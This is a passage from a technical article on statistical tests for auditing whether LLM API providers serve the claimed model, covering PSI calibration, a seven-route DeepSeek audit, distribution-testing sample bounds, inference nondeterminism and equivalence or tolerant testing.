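The Population Stability Index, or PSI, is a popular measure that normally gets neither a correction nor a p-value. Companies use it to monitor the data going into their prediction models. It is the sum of the two KL divergences:

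PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 a moderate change, and one of 0.25 or more a change that requires action. These cut-offs are the same for every sample size and number of categories, but the sampling noise depends on both. Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo showed in 2021 that when the distribution has not changed, nm/(n+m) times the PSI of two samples of sizes n and m has approximately a chi-square distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of categories. The average PSI is then about (k−1)(1/n + 1/m).

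| Answers on each side | False-alarm rate of the 0.10 cut-off | Cut-off that gives 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.0019 |

With 10,000 answers on each side, a PSI of 0.09 counts as "little change", although the corresponding chi-square statistic is 450, far above its 5% threshold of 9.49. The change in the colour prompt has a true PSI of 0.0475, so with enough data the fixed cut-off would always miss it.

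Ba proposes replacing the cut-offs with calibrated ones, and illustrates the difference with an invented banking chatbot that handles 5,000 messages a week in five categories. From one week to the next, the share of messages about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The PSI is 0.036, well inside the "little change" band, but the calibrated statistic is 90.5. Ba also warns against using the formula for a known reference, which multiplies the PSI by the size of the new sample, to compare two samples of equal size. This makes the statistic twice as large as it should be and raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

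The calibrated cut-off is the right one for deciding whether anything has changed. But the people who chose 0.10 presumably wanted to know whether the change was big enough to matter, and a p-value doesn't measure that. With 10,000 answers in each sample, the calibrated rule flags a change at a PSI of 0.002, which few of the chatbot's users would care about. Ba suggests reporting an estimate of the divergence, with a confidence interval, alongside the p-value, which seems sensible.

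### An audit of seven DeepSeek endpoints

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, applied most of these methods to real endpoints. The researchers tested seven routes to the 31 July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model: the official API and six other providers. They used 12 prompts that ask for a random choice among two to four digits, sometimes with stated weights, and counted anything other than a listed digit as OTHER. They sent each prompt to each route 50 times, at temperature 1 and with a one-token limit, for 600 requests per route and 4,200 in all. Auditing one route costs about a third of a cent at DeepSeek's list prices.

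For the reference, Wu and colleagues requested the 20 most likely next tokens and their log-probabilities from the official API, once per prompt. They merged any digit with an expected count below one into OTHER before sampling the other providers. For each route and prompt, they added one imaginary answer to the 50 real ones, divided among the categories in proportion to the reference, and estimated the KL divergence of the route from the reference. To remove the estimate's bias, they simulated 20,000 samples from the reference, computed the same estimate for each, and subtracted the average. A route's score is the mean of the corrected estimates over the 12 prompts. They also used the simulations to compute p-values, which they corrected for testing seven routes at once.

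| Route | Mean KL divergence from counts | Same, from the route's own log-probabilities | Terminal-Bench pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | −0.0007 | 0.0001 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | – | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.171 | 37.1% |
| Ark | 0.159 | – | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | – | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.308 | 58.4% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | – | 50.6% |

The official API passed, with a p-value of 0.5. The other six routes each failed with a corrected p-value of 0.00035, the smallest possible with 20,000 simulations and a correction for seven routes. The differences are sizeable, with even the lowest of the six scores nearly five times the KL divergence in the colour example. The researchers calculated that the audit had a 90% chance of detecting a mean divergence of 0.031.

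It is less clear why the providers failed. Only DeepInfra declared that it serves the model at lower precision. Different serving software could also shift the probabilities, and Wu and colleagues note that the test can't identify a cause. As a control, the official API supplied the reference and then passed a comparison with itself. This shows that the p-values are about right for that endpoint, but not that a faithful copy of the model on someone else's servers would pass. Checking that would have required a second deployment known to be faithful. The p-values also rest on the assumptions that the reference is exact and the 50 answers are independent, and the stored records don't show whether requests were retried or in what order the routes were sampled.

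Three of the routes, including the official one, return log-probabilities, which give a second estimate of the same divergence. After removing each prompt's average, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.971 across the 36 combinations of prompt and route, and a lower rank correlation of 0.657. Wu and colleagues tested the agreement by permuting the route labels and got a p-value of 1/6 (0.167), the lowest possible because three routes have only six orderings. The agreement is encouraging evidence that 50 answers per prompt measure the divergence as intended, though the providers also control the log-probabilities.

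The score barely predicts how well the model works. All seven routes correctly answered between 69.7% and 74.7% of the 198 hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and the differences are within sampling error. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, the correlation between score and pass rate is 0.08. Aliyun had by far the largest divergence but did nearly as well as the official API, and Ark and StreamLake did better.

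DigitalOcean did worst on Terminal-Bench, although its score on the first measure was among the smallest. It stood out on a second measure, for which each route generated 20 texts of 500 tokens. For each token, the researchers calculated the surprise (minus the log-probability under the reference) and subtracted its expected value. They then averaged these differences over each text and took the absolute value. The largest deviation in a DigitalOcean text was 0.060, compared with 0.035 for the official API. DigitalOcean's pass rate fell from 83% on the shortest quarter of the tasks to 14% on the longest, and the researchers suggest that occasional large deviations do more harm in long tasks. But the other providers' average also fell, from 77% to 28%, and 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow server would explain just as well as an altered model.

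## Can a test work when there are more categories than samples?

An auditor who records every next token separately, instead of sorting tokens into a few groups, may have 100,000 categories. Learning all their probabilities to within a total variation distance of 0.1 takes about 2.5 million answers. Detecting a change of that size can take fewer than 30,000 answers, even if all tokens are equally likely and three-quarters of them never appear in the sample. The simplest test that does this counts how often answers repeat.

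### Counting matches

A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, each pair shares a birthday with probability 1/365, so we expect 0.69 matching pairs. Any uneven distribution produces more matches on average, so an excess of matches is evidence that a distribution is not uniform.

Two independent answers match with probability Σpᵢ², and n answers form n(n−1)/2 pairs. The expected number of matches is therefore

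n(n−1)/2 · Σ pᵢ²

If each probability is written as 1/k + dᵢ, the deviations dᵢ add up to zero, so Σpᵢ² = 1/k + Σdᵢ². If the distribution is at total variation distance ε from uniform, the absolute deviations add up to 2ε, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least 4ε²/k. The expected number of matches is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²) times the number expected under the uniform distribution. For ε = 0.1, this is an increase of at least 4%.

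Whether the auditor can see such an increase depends on the sampling noise. Under the uniform distribution, a match between the first and second answers doesn't affect the chance of a match between the second and third. The number of matches therefore varies about as much as if all the pairs were independent. Its mean is about n²/(2k), and its standard deviation is the square root of that, n/√(2k). The change adds at least 2ε²n²/k matches, which is

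2√2 · nε²/√k

standard deviations, so n has to be of order √k/ε². For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the increase has to be about 2.5 standard deviations. This takes 0.88√k/ε² answers, or about 28,000 for 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1. The auditor would expect 3,920 matches from the uniform distribution and at least 4,077 after the change, with a standard deviation of about 63.

Goldreich and Ron proposed this test in 2000 and showed that on the order of √k/ε⁴ answers are enough. In *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016), Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues calculated the variance more carefully and proved that on the order of √k/ε² are enough for the same test. But their theorem is a poor guide to the actual sample size, because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality and other loose bounds. In the example, it guarantees a success probability of 3/4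 only with at least 25 million answers, ten times as many as are needed to learn the distribution.

With a uniform reference, Pearson's statistic is a count of matches in disguise. If M pairs match, then

X² = k − n + 2kM/n

The two tests therefore always agree if the auditor sets both thresholds by simulation. Koehler and Larntz's condition that n²/k be at least 10 means the auditor should expect at least about five matches.

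### Why no test can do much better

Paninski (2008), in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proved that on the order of √k/ε² samples are also necessary. He used the paired tokens that make learning hard. For each pair, a hidden coin toss decides which token has probability (1 + 2ε)/k and which has (1 − 2ε)/k. The auditor knows how the tokens are paired but not how the tosses came out. The total variation distance from uniform is exactly ε, and for ε = 0.1 each pair splits 60–40, as before.

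The first answer from a token pair gives the auditor no information, because the toss was equally likely to give either token the larger share. A second answer from the same pair gives a little, because it repeats the first with probability 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52, compared with 0.50 under the uniform distribution. In general, the probability of a repeat is ½ + 2ε², and the chi-square divergence between the two cases is 16ε⁴.

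Among n answers, about n²/k pairs of answers come from the same token pair. Their combined evidence is 16n²ε⁴/k, which has to reach 6.2 for 80% power with 5% false alarms. This takes about 0.62√k/ε² answers, or 20,000 in the example. Counting matches without knowing which tokens are paired took 28,000, so knowing the pairs doesn't help much.

Paninski's theorem rules out a reliable test when n is below about 0.32√k/ε², which is 10,000 answers here. With 5,000 answers, his bound implies that the false-alarm rate and the worst-case miss rate of any test add up to at least 0.65.

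### From a uniform reference to any known one

Next-token distributions are rarely uniform, but Goldreich showed in 2016 how to turn a test against any known reference distribution into a test of uniformity. For the colour prompt, the method divides blue into 14 shades, green into three and red into two, and leaves yellow as one. Whenever the model answers with a colour, the tester picks one of its shades at random. Under the old distribution, each of the 20 shades has probability 0.05. Under any other distribution, the shades' total variation distance from uniform equals the colours' distance from the old distribution, because the random choice splits each colour's change equally among its shades.

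After the change, two answers land on the same shade with probability 0.0526 instead of 0.05. The relative increase is 0.053, which equals the chi-square divergence. Real probabilities seldom divide this evenly, and some may be tiny. Goldreich handles this by mixing in samples from a uniform distribution, which increases the number of samples needed by only a constant factor. On the order of √k/ε² answers are therefore enough for any known reference distribution. According to *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023), the uniform distribution is the hardest reference to test against on k categories.

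### When both distributions are unknown

An auditor with two sets of answers can also look for matches. Let xᵢ be the number of times answer i occurs in the earlier sample and yᵢ the number in the current one, with samples of equal size. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, use the statistic

Z = Σ ((xᵢ − yᵢ)² − xᵢ − yᵢ) / (xᵢ + yᵢ)

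where the sum covers the answers that occurred at least once. If an answer's probability has not changed, each occurrence is equally likely to be in either sample, as if a fair coin had decided. The average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² is then xᵢ + yᵢ, so the term averages zero. An answer that occurs once in total adds nothing. One that occurs twice adds 1 if both occurrences are in the same sample and subtracts 1 if there is one in each. For rare answers, the test therefore compares matches within samples with matches between them.

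Z equals the two-sample version of Pearson's statistic minus the number of different answers seen. Shuffling the pooled answers doesn't change that number, so a permutation test gives the same p-value with either statistic. Balakrishnan and Wasserman point out that the proof that Z is optimal uses a threshold from a loose bound on its variance, so it doesn't cover the permutation threshold that an auditor would normally choose.

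Chan and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed from each distribution is of the order of the larger of

k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε²

The second term is the number of samples needed to test against a known uniform reference, and the problem is no easier when the reference is unknown. The first term comes from a mixture of common and rare tokens. Suppose the two models assign the same probability b to each of a set of common tokens and put the remaining probability ε on rare ones. Each model has its own k/4 rare tokens, which the other never produces, so the total variation distance between the models is ε.

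If the model had not changed, the auditor would expect about 4n²ε²/k rare-token matches between the two samples, and their absence would reveal the change. But the common tokens also produce about n²b matches, and this number fluctuates by about n√b. A token that has appeared only twice could be common or rare, so the auditor can't tell which matches come from rare tokens. The common tokens hide the change best when b is about 1/n. Much more likely tokens would appear often enough for the auditor to recognise them, and much less likely ones would produce fewer chance matches. With b = 1/n the fluctuation is √n, so the missing matches become noticeable only when n²ε²/k exceeds √n, or equivalently when n exceeds k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). An auditor who knew the reference distribution could exclude the common tokens. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes an earlier version of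 this construction.

The table compares the three tasks for ε = 0.1. The figures for the two tests leave out constants, and those for learning use the bound k/(4ε²) on the average error.

| Categories | Test against a known reference | Two-sample test, answers on each side | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 100,000 | 32,000 | 46,000 | 2.5 million |
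| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 25 million |

At this ε, testing takes fewer answers than there are categories only when k is above 10,000. Above that same k, not knowing the reference increases the number of answers needed by more than a constant factor. In general, both happen when k exceeds 1/ε⁴.

A large stored sample can make up for not knowing the reference distribution. Balakrishnan and Wasserman summarise results for samples of unequal size, which show that an auditor with N stored answers needs on the order of k/(ε²√N) new ones, but never fewer than √k/ε². With 100,000 possible tokens, storing 100,000 answers reduces the number of new answers needed from 46,000 to 32,000, and storing more can reduce it further only by a constant factor.

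The choice of statistic matters more when the samples differ in size. In simulations with 400 categories, a version of Z sometimes lost power when one sample grew from 200 to 2,000 and the other stayed at 200. The sum of absolute differences between the two samples' frequencies did about as well as a test that compares one sample with a known distribution.

Demanding more certainty is fairly cheap. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives the two-sample size for any allowed error probability δ as a constant times

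k^(2/3) ln^(1/3)(1/δ)/ε^(4/3) + (√k ln^(1/2)(1/δ) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

For 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, reducing δ from 5% to one in a million nearly doubles the number of samples needed. Repeating a basic test and taking the majority result would multiply the basic test's sample count by about ln(1/δ), which is more than four times as large at one in a million as at 5%.

### Why Pearson's test loses power

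With an uneven reference, Pearson's statistic no longer just counts matches, and very rare answers can make it extremely noisy. When nothing has changed, its variance is

2(k−1) + (Σ 1/pᵢ − k² − 2k + 2)/n

For a uniform reference, Σ 1/pᵢ = k² and the variance is close to 2k. If some probabilities are tiny, Σ 1/pᵢ is much larger and can dominate the variance.

Balakrishnan and Wasserman study a reference with 2,000 categories in which the i-th most common category has probability proportional to 1/i. The most common category has probability 0.12. In a sample of 200, the rarest category has an expected count of 0.012, and seeing it once adds about 80 to Pearson's statistic. The standard deviation of the statistic is 257, four times that for a uniform reference.

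Suppose the most common answer rises from 12% to 32% and all the others shrink in proportion. A person counting that one answer would notice, because it would appear about 64 times instead of 24. But Pearson's statistic falls from an average of 1,999 to about 1,620, because the rare answers that contribute most of its value have become rarer. The test reports a change only when the statistic is large, so this change makes it less likely to report one.

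The truncated chi-square statistic fixes both problems:

T = Σ ((xᵢ − npᵢ)² − xᵢ) / max(pᵢ, 1/k)

The denominator never falls below 1/k, so no rare answer can dominate the variance. Subtracting xᵢ removes each answer's own sampling noise, so T no longer falls just because rare answers have become rarer. In the example, T rises by about 2.4 standard deviations. Balakrishnan and Wasserman prove that the test based on T needs only on the order of √k/ε² answers, the minimax rate, for every reference. Their proof uses a threshold 4.5 standard deviations above zero for a 5% false-alarm rate. In practice, they find the threshold by simulating samples from the reference, which gives a lower value and more power.

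Their simulations used 200 samples and 2,000 categories, with 1,000 trials for each setting. When the reference was uniform, all the tests performed about equally well, whether every category changed or only two did. When the reference followed the 1/i law and only the two most common answers changed, Pearson's test and the likelihood-ratio test could fail badly even for large changes. The truncated test did much better there, but it was weaker than the others when every category changed by the same absolute amount. Such a change is relatively largest in the rare answers, which the truncated test gives less weight. The truncated test is optimal in the worst case but isn't the best test for every reference. An auditor who expects the common answers to shift has good reason to use it.

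### When the reference makes the test cheaper

The worst-case order √k/ε² comes from the uniform distribution. Valiant and Valiant (2017), in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, found the cost for each individual reference. Apart from some unusual cases, it is of order

(Σ pᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2) / ε²

The numerator is called the 2/3-norm of p. It equals √k for a uniform distribution on k categories and is smaller for any other distribution on them.

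Balakrishnan and Wasserman call the exponent 2/3 "certainly not intuitive", but it follows from asking how best to hide a change. Suppose an adversary raises or lowers each pᵢ by an amount eᵢ, choosing the directions at random. As in Paninski's construction, the auditor learns only from repeated answers. Chan and colleagues quote a bound for this situation, by which the auditor needs at least on the order of

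(Σ eᵢ⁴/pᵢ²)^(−1/2)

answers. The adversary wants this to be as large as possible while the amounts eᵢ add up to 2ε. The best choice is to make eᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(2/3), and substituting it gives the 2/3-norm divided by 4ε².

Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Each of the others has probability 10⁻⁶ and adds 10⁻⁴ to the sum, so together they add 10. The common token adds 0.93. The 2/3-norm is 10.93^(3/2), or about 36, compared with √k = 316. If we ignore constants, detecting a change of 0.01 takes about 360,000 answers instead of 3.2 million.

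For a change of 0.1, the same formula gives 3,600, but this is only an upper limit. The rare tokens have a total probability of 0.1, so a change that large would either lower the common token's probability or concentrate the remaining probability on a few tokens, and both are easy to notice. Valiant and Valiant's lower bound accounts for this by leaving out the most common answer and a set of the rarest ones with a total probability of order ε. For example, if the model always gives the same answer, about 3/ε answers are enough.

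Their test also treats the rarest answers separately. It reports a change if these answers appear too often in total, or if a chi-square statistic for the remaining answers, with pᵢ^(2/3) in the denominator, is too large. The test did well in all of Balakrishnan and Wasserman's simulations, but the auditor has to decide which answers count as rare, and the best choice depends on the unknown size of the change. The auditor can try several choices and correct for the number of tries, which slightly reduces the test's power.

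An auditor comparing two sets of samples benefits less from an uneven distribution than one with a known reference. Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur (2019), in *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions*, found how the number of samples needed for the two-sample test depends on the distribution's shape, up to logarithmic factors. For a wide range of shapes, the test needs substantially more samples than one with a known reference, because the auditor does not know which answers are supposed to be common.

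### Distances that no test can handle

These guarantees hold for total variation but can be impossible for other distances. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) shows this for KL divergence with only two categories. Suppose the old model always answers "yes", and the new one answers "no" with probability δ. The KL divergence of new from old is infinite however small δ is, but seeing a "no" takes on the order of 1/δ answers, so no fixed number of answers is enough to detect the change for every δ. The same argument applies to the chi-square divergence.

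Very small nonzero probabilities are also a problem. If "no" rises from a probability of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, the chi-square divergence is about 1, nearly 20 times its value in the colour example, but an auditor would still need about 3 million answers to see a single "no".

If the reference is uniform, no answer is that rare, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that a test for KL divergence then needs only on the order of √k samples. Hellinger distance avoids this difficulty for any reference. Testing whether it is at least ε takes on the order of √k/ε² samples when the reference is known, and the smaller of k^(3/4)/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(8/3) when it isn't. For 100,000 tokens and a Hellinger distance of 0.1, an unknown reference requires on the order of 560,000 answers from each side, compared with 32,000 answers when the reference is known. The number is so high partly because a Hellinger distance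 of 0.1 can correspond to a total variation distance of only 0.01.

### Whole texts as categories

An auditor might treat each complete reply as its own category. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. Ignoring constants, the number of replies needed in the worst case for ε = 0.1 is 10¹²⁷ with a known reference and about 10¹⁶⁸ on each side without one, so no auditor can be guaranteed to detect every change of that size. A million replies would almost certainly all be different if the model chose uniformly among these texts, and also if one text in each pair were more likely than the other and the auditor didn't know which, as in Paninski's construction.

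Real replies are much less varied, which can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose that at each of the 50 positions, the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, independently of the other positions. There are about 10¹⁵ possible texts and √k is 34 million, but the 2/3-norm is only about 31,000. Balakrishnan and Wasserman note that some reference distributions are testable even with infinitely many categories. But when the positions are independent, their norms multiply, so doubling the reply's length to 100 tokens squares the norm, to over 900 million. To use this result, the auditor also has to know the probability of every text under the old model.

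Assumptions about how a distribution can change may help more. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a result for networks of variables in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. If the whole distribution changes, some small group of variables must also change noticeably, so the auditor can test the small groups. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, not exponentially. A language model's next token can depend on everything before it, so this result does not directly apply.

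The worst-case rate also doesn't determine how many replies an auditor needs to detect the changes that providers actually make. An auditor can group texts by some feature, or use a kernel test, which compares texts by their similarity and so doesn't need exact repeats. Either method will miss some changes. But a dozen replies from each model are enough to detect a change like the earlier one in full stops, from 10% of replies to 90%, even though there are 10²⁵⁰ possible texts.

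## How can a test ignore harmless variation and still catch a real change?

Given enough answers, a standard identity or two-sample test will detect any difference, however small. Two honest deployments of the same model differ slightly, so an auditor who keeps collecting answers will eventually accuse every provider. To avoid this, the auditor has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable and design the test to allow them.

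Yuan, Li and colleagues ran the same models under different hardware and server settings (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025). For one question, they give the next-token probabilities at the point where two runs of a model first differed.

| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
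| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |
| All others | 0.20% | 0.17% |

The total variation distance is 0.031 and the chi-square divergence is 0.0040. If the auditor knew the distribution in the first column exactly and sampled from the one in the second, Pearson's test would detect the difference 80% of the time after about 3,200 answers, and almost always after 10,000.

A single rounding step can explain the whole difference. The model ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps seven bits of the fraction, so the numbers it can represent between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the score of "know" falls by 0.125 and the other scores stay the same, the first column becomes almost identical to the second. The FP16 format keeps ten bits, which makes the steps an eighth as large, so detecting one would take about 64 times as many answers.

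This case is extreme because the top two tokens were nearly tied. A small change of δ in one token's score moves its probability p by about p(1−p)δ, which is largest when p is one half. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts with such near-ties, so their prompts are sensitive to rounding as well as to a changed model.

### Why honest endpoints vary

At temperature zero, the serving software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should get the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to the number of other requests the server is handling.

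Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times, every result was identical to the last bit. This conflicts with the common explanation that a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order its parallel cores finish.

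The order of the additions changes because servers process requests in batches. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums for different requests. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a customer cannot see or control.

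Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the software kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a test with a smaller model, fixing the order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

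Hardware and software also affect a model's results. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size at temperature zero. Across these combinations, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 but did not vary in a 32-bit format. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, hardware and temperature fixed and compared six inference engines, the programs that run a model. The same reasoning model solved between 62% and 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, depending on the engine. They attribute such gaps partly to rounding and partly to each engine's default way of processing the scores.

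A customer would want to know about a drop of 16 points, even if the provider is serving the right weights in good faith. Because honest variation can be harmful, the auditor has to decide whether the test should allow all of it or only the harmless part.

### Equivalence testing

One solution is to reverse the hypotheses. An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that nothing has changed, so a finding of "no change" may only mean that there were too few answers. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the distributions differ by at least a stated margin, and the result is "equivalent" only if the data rule this out. At the 5% level, the probability of wrongly finding equivalence is at most 5%. The method became established in drug research, where companies need to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one (Liu and Gandy, 2026, *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*).

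The simplest version uses two one-sided tests. Suppose blue had a known probability of 0.70 and the auditor will accept anything between 0.65 and 0.75. One test must reject a probability of 0.65 or less, and the other must reject 0.75 or more, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for blue's probability lies entirely within the accepted range. If the probability is still 0.70, the auditor needs about 720 answers for an 80% chance of declaring equivalence. With two samples and no known reference, the auditor needs about 1,440 answers in each sample. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers.

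Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, extend the idea to several categories. In terms of total variation, their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the two sets of observed frequencies.
2. If it is below the margin, find the pair of distributions exactly at the margin that fits the counts best. Otherwise, use the observed frequencies themselves.
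3. Simulate many pairs of samples from these distributions and compute the distance for each pair.
4. Declare equivalence if the observed distance is smaller than 95% of the simulated ones.

In large samples, the procedure wrongly declares equivalence at most 5% of the time when the true distance equals the margin, and almost never when it is larger. If some answers have the same probability in both distributions, the error rate can stay below 5%, which slightly reduces the test's power. This happens because the absolute value |pᵢ − qᵢ| has a corner at zero, where the usual theory of such simulations does not hold.

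Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin to the smallest value at which the test would have a chosen power with the available sample. With few answers, that margin may be wide enough to include changes that customers would notice. It seems better to choose the margin based on how the model is used and then collect enough answers to reach that power.

An equivalence test suits an auditor who wants to certify an endpoint. It makes a poor alarm because, with too few answers, it fails to establish equivalence even if nothing has changed.

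### Tolerant testing

A tolerant test keeps "no change" as the null hypothesis but widens it to include small differences from the reference. The test must accept this hypothesis if the distance from the reference is at most ε₁ and report a change if the distance is at least ε₂. Either verdict is allowed between these thresholds.

With a few categories, a test that tolerates harmless variation needs more answers mainly because it must detect a narrower gap. Suppose an auditor tests only for a fall in blue's probability, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Distinguishing 0.70 from 0.60 takes about 140 answers. If the auditor also wants to tolerate a fall to 0.65, the test must distinguish 0.65 from 0.60, which takes about 570.

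With many categories, tolerance can be far more expensive. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, proved that with a known reference any test needs at least on the order of

√k/ε₂² + (k/ln k) · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²)

answers. Their own test achieves this rate without the division by ln k. If both distributions are unknown, the cost of the ordinary two-sample test replaces the first term, and the second stays the same. The table shows the result for 100,000 tokens and ε₂ = 0.1, leaving out constants.

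| Tolerated distance ε₁ | Lower bound | Test by Canonne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.001 | 32,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 130,000 |
| 0.05 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |

The last figure is as large as the number of answers needed to learn the whole distribution. More complicated methods that estimate the distance directly need a number of answers on the order of the lower bound in that row, but this is still about eight times as many as a test without tolerance needs.

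A small tolerance adds little to the number of samples needed. At this k and ε₂, the first term dominates as long as ε₁ is below about 1/√k, or 0.003. The rounding difference in the example from Yuan and colleagues was ten times larger than that.

The number of samples needed rises for two reasons. The first is that match counts depend on squared differences, so a small change concentrated on one token can affect them much more than a larger change spread over many. In the earlier example with 100,000 equally likely tokens and 28,000 answers, a change of 0.1 spread evenly over all tokens added about 157 matching pairs, but a change of 0.01 that all goes to a single token adds about 39,000. Canonne and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's term by an amount that grows with its estimated difference, which stops one token from dominating the total.

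No such correction removes the second problem. Suppose an acceptable change raises or lowers a random quarter of the token probabilities by 40%, and an unacceptable one raises or lowers all of them by 20%. Their total variation distances from uniform are 0.05 and 0.10. But a quarter of 0.40² equals 0.20², so the average squared change is the same, and both changes produce the same expected number of matching pairs. If increases and decreases are equally common, the expected number of matching triples is also the same. The auditor therefore has to look at tokens that occur at least four times, which are rare. Telling the two changes apart takes about 280,000 answers, ten times as many as detecting the larger one when no change is acceptable.

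More elaborate pairs of changes also agree on the number of matches among four, five and more samples. These numbers depend on powers of the probabilities, but the distance depends on absolute values, which polynomials approximate poorly near zero. Canonne and colleagues use this to construct acceptable and unacceptable distributions that look alike in all the low powers of their probabilities. In effect, as ε₁ grows, the task changes from testing for a difference to estimating its size.

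Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, found that the choice of statistic also affects how much deviation a test can tolerate without losing its guarantee. They studied a simplified model with normally distributed noise in each of k coordinates. When no deviation is acceptable, a chi-square test and a test based on the sum of absolute values are equally good in this model, up to constants. But the second test can tolerate deviations about k^(1/4) times as large, or about 18 times when k is 100,000, because the noise in its statistic hardly grows with the size of the tolerated deviation, as it does in the chi-square statistic.

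Setting the threshold is still hard in practice. These theorems contain unspecified constants, and simulating the reference alone no longer works, because the threshold must also cover every distribution within ε₁ of it. Balakrishnan and Wasserman listed choosing thresholds that are not needlessly high as an important open problem.

### A set of acceptable configurations

Total variation distance treats all small changes alike, but honest providers change a model in particular ways, such as altering the temperature or adding a system prompt. The auditor can therefore list the acceptable configurations, which together form a composite null hypothesis, and accept the endpoint if any of them could have produced the answers. The test's false-alarm rate is then the highest rate under any listed configuration, so the auditor must use the highest threshold that any of them needs.

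The list can easily become too broad. In the colour example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 changes the old probabilities to 0.602 for blue, 0.184 for green, 0.135 for red and 0.079 for yellow. The new distribution (0.60, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08) is only 0.017 from these in total variation. An auditor who accepts any temperature up to 1.3 therefore has to detect a chi-square divergence of 0.003 instead of 0.053. This takes about 3,200 answers instead of 206 when the reference is known.

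Longer answers give the auditor more evidence. Temperature affects every response, but a provider that saves money by sending some requests to a cheaper model changes only the responses to those requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses this difference. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights to run it locally and score each response that the endpoint returns.

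The score compares the surprisal of each token (minus its log-probability) with its expected value, the entropy, as Wu and colleagues did for the DeepSeek endpoints. For a response with several tokens, the score at temperature T is

z(T) = Σ (surprisal − entropy) / √(Σ variance of the surprisal)

where the sums run over the tokens. If the claimed model wrote the response at temperature T, the score is roughly a standard normal variable. As a one-token illustration, the old colour distribution has an entropy of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.88. A yellow answer has a surprisal of 3.00 and a score of 2.4, and a blue answer has a score of −0.6.

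The auditor does not know the provider's temperature, so the test tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the responses' scores sum to nearly zero. This removes most shifts that affect the whole batch. The test then counts the responses that still score above 3.

To set the threshold, the researchers generated honest responses locally under 16 to 19 configurations for each model and type of request. The configurations included different temperatures, limits on which tokens the model may choose, penalties for repetition, a default system prompt and weights stored at lower precision. They simulated 2,000 audits for each configuration, found the 95th percentile of the count, and used the largest of these percentiles as the threshold.

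### How the test did on real endpoints

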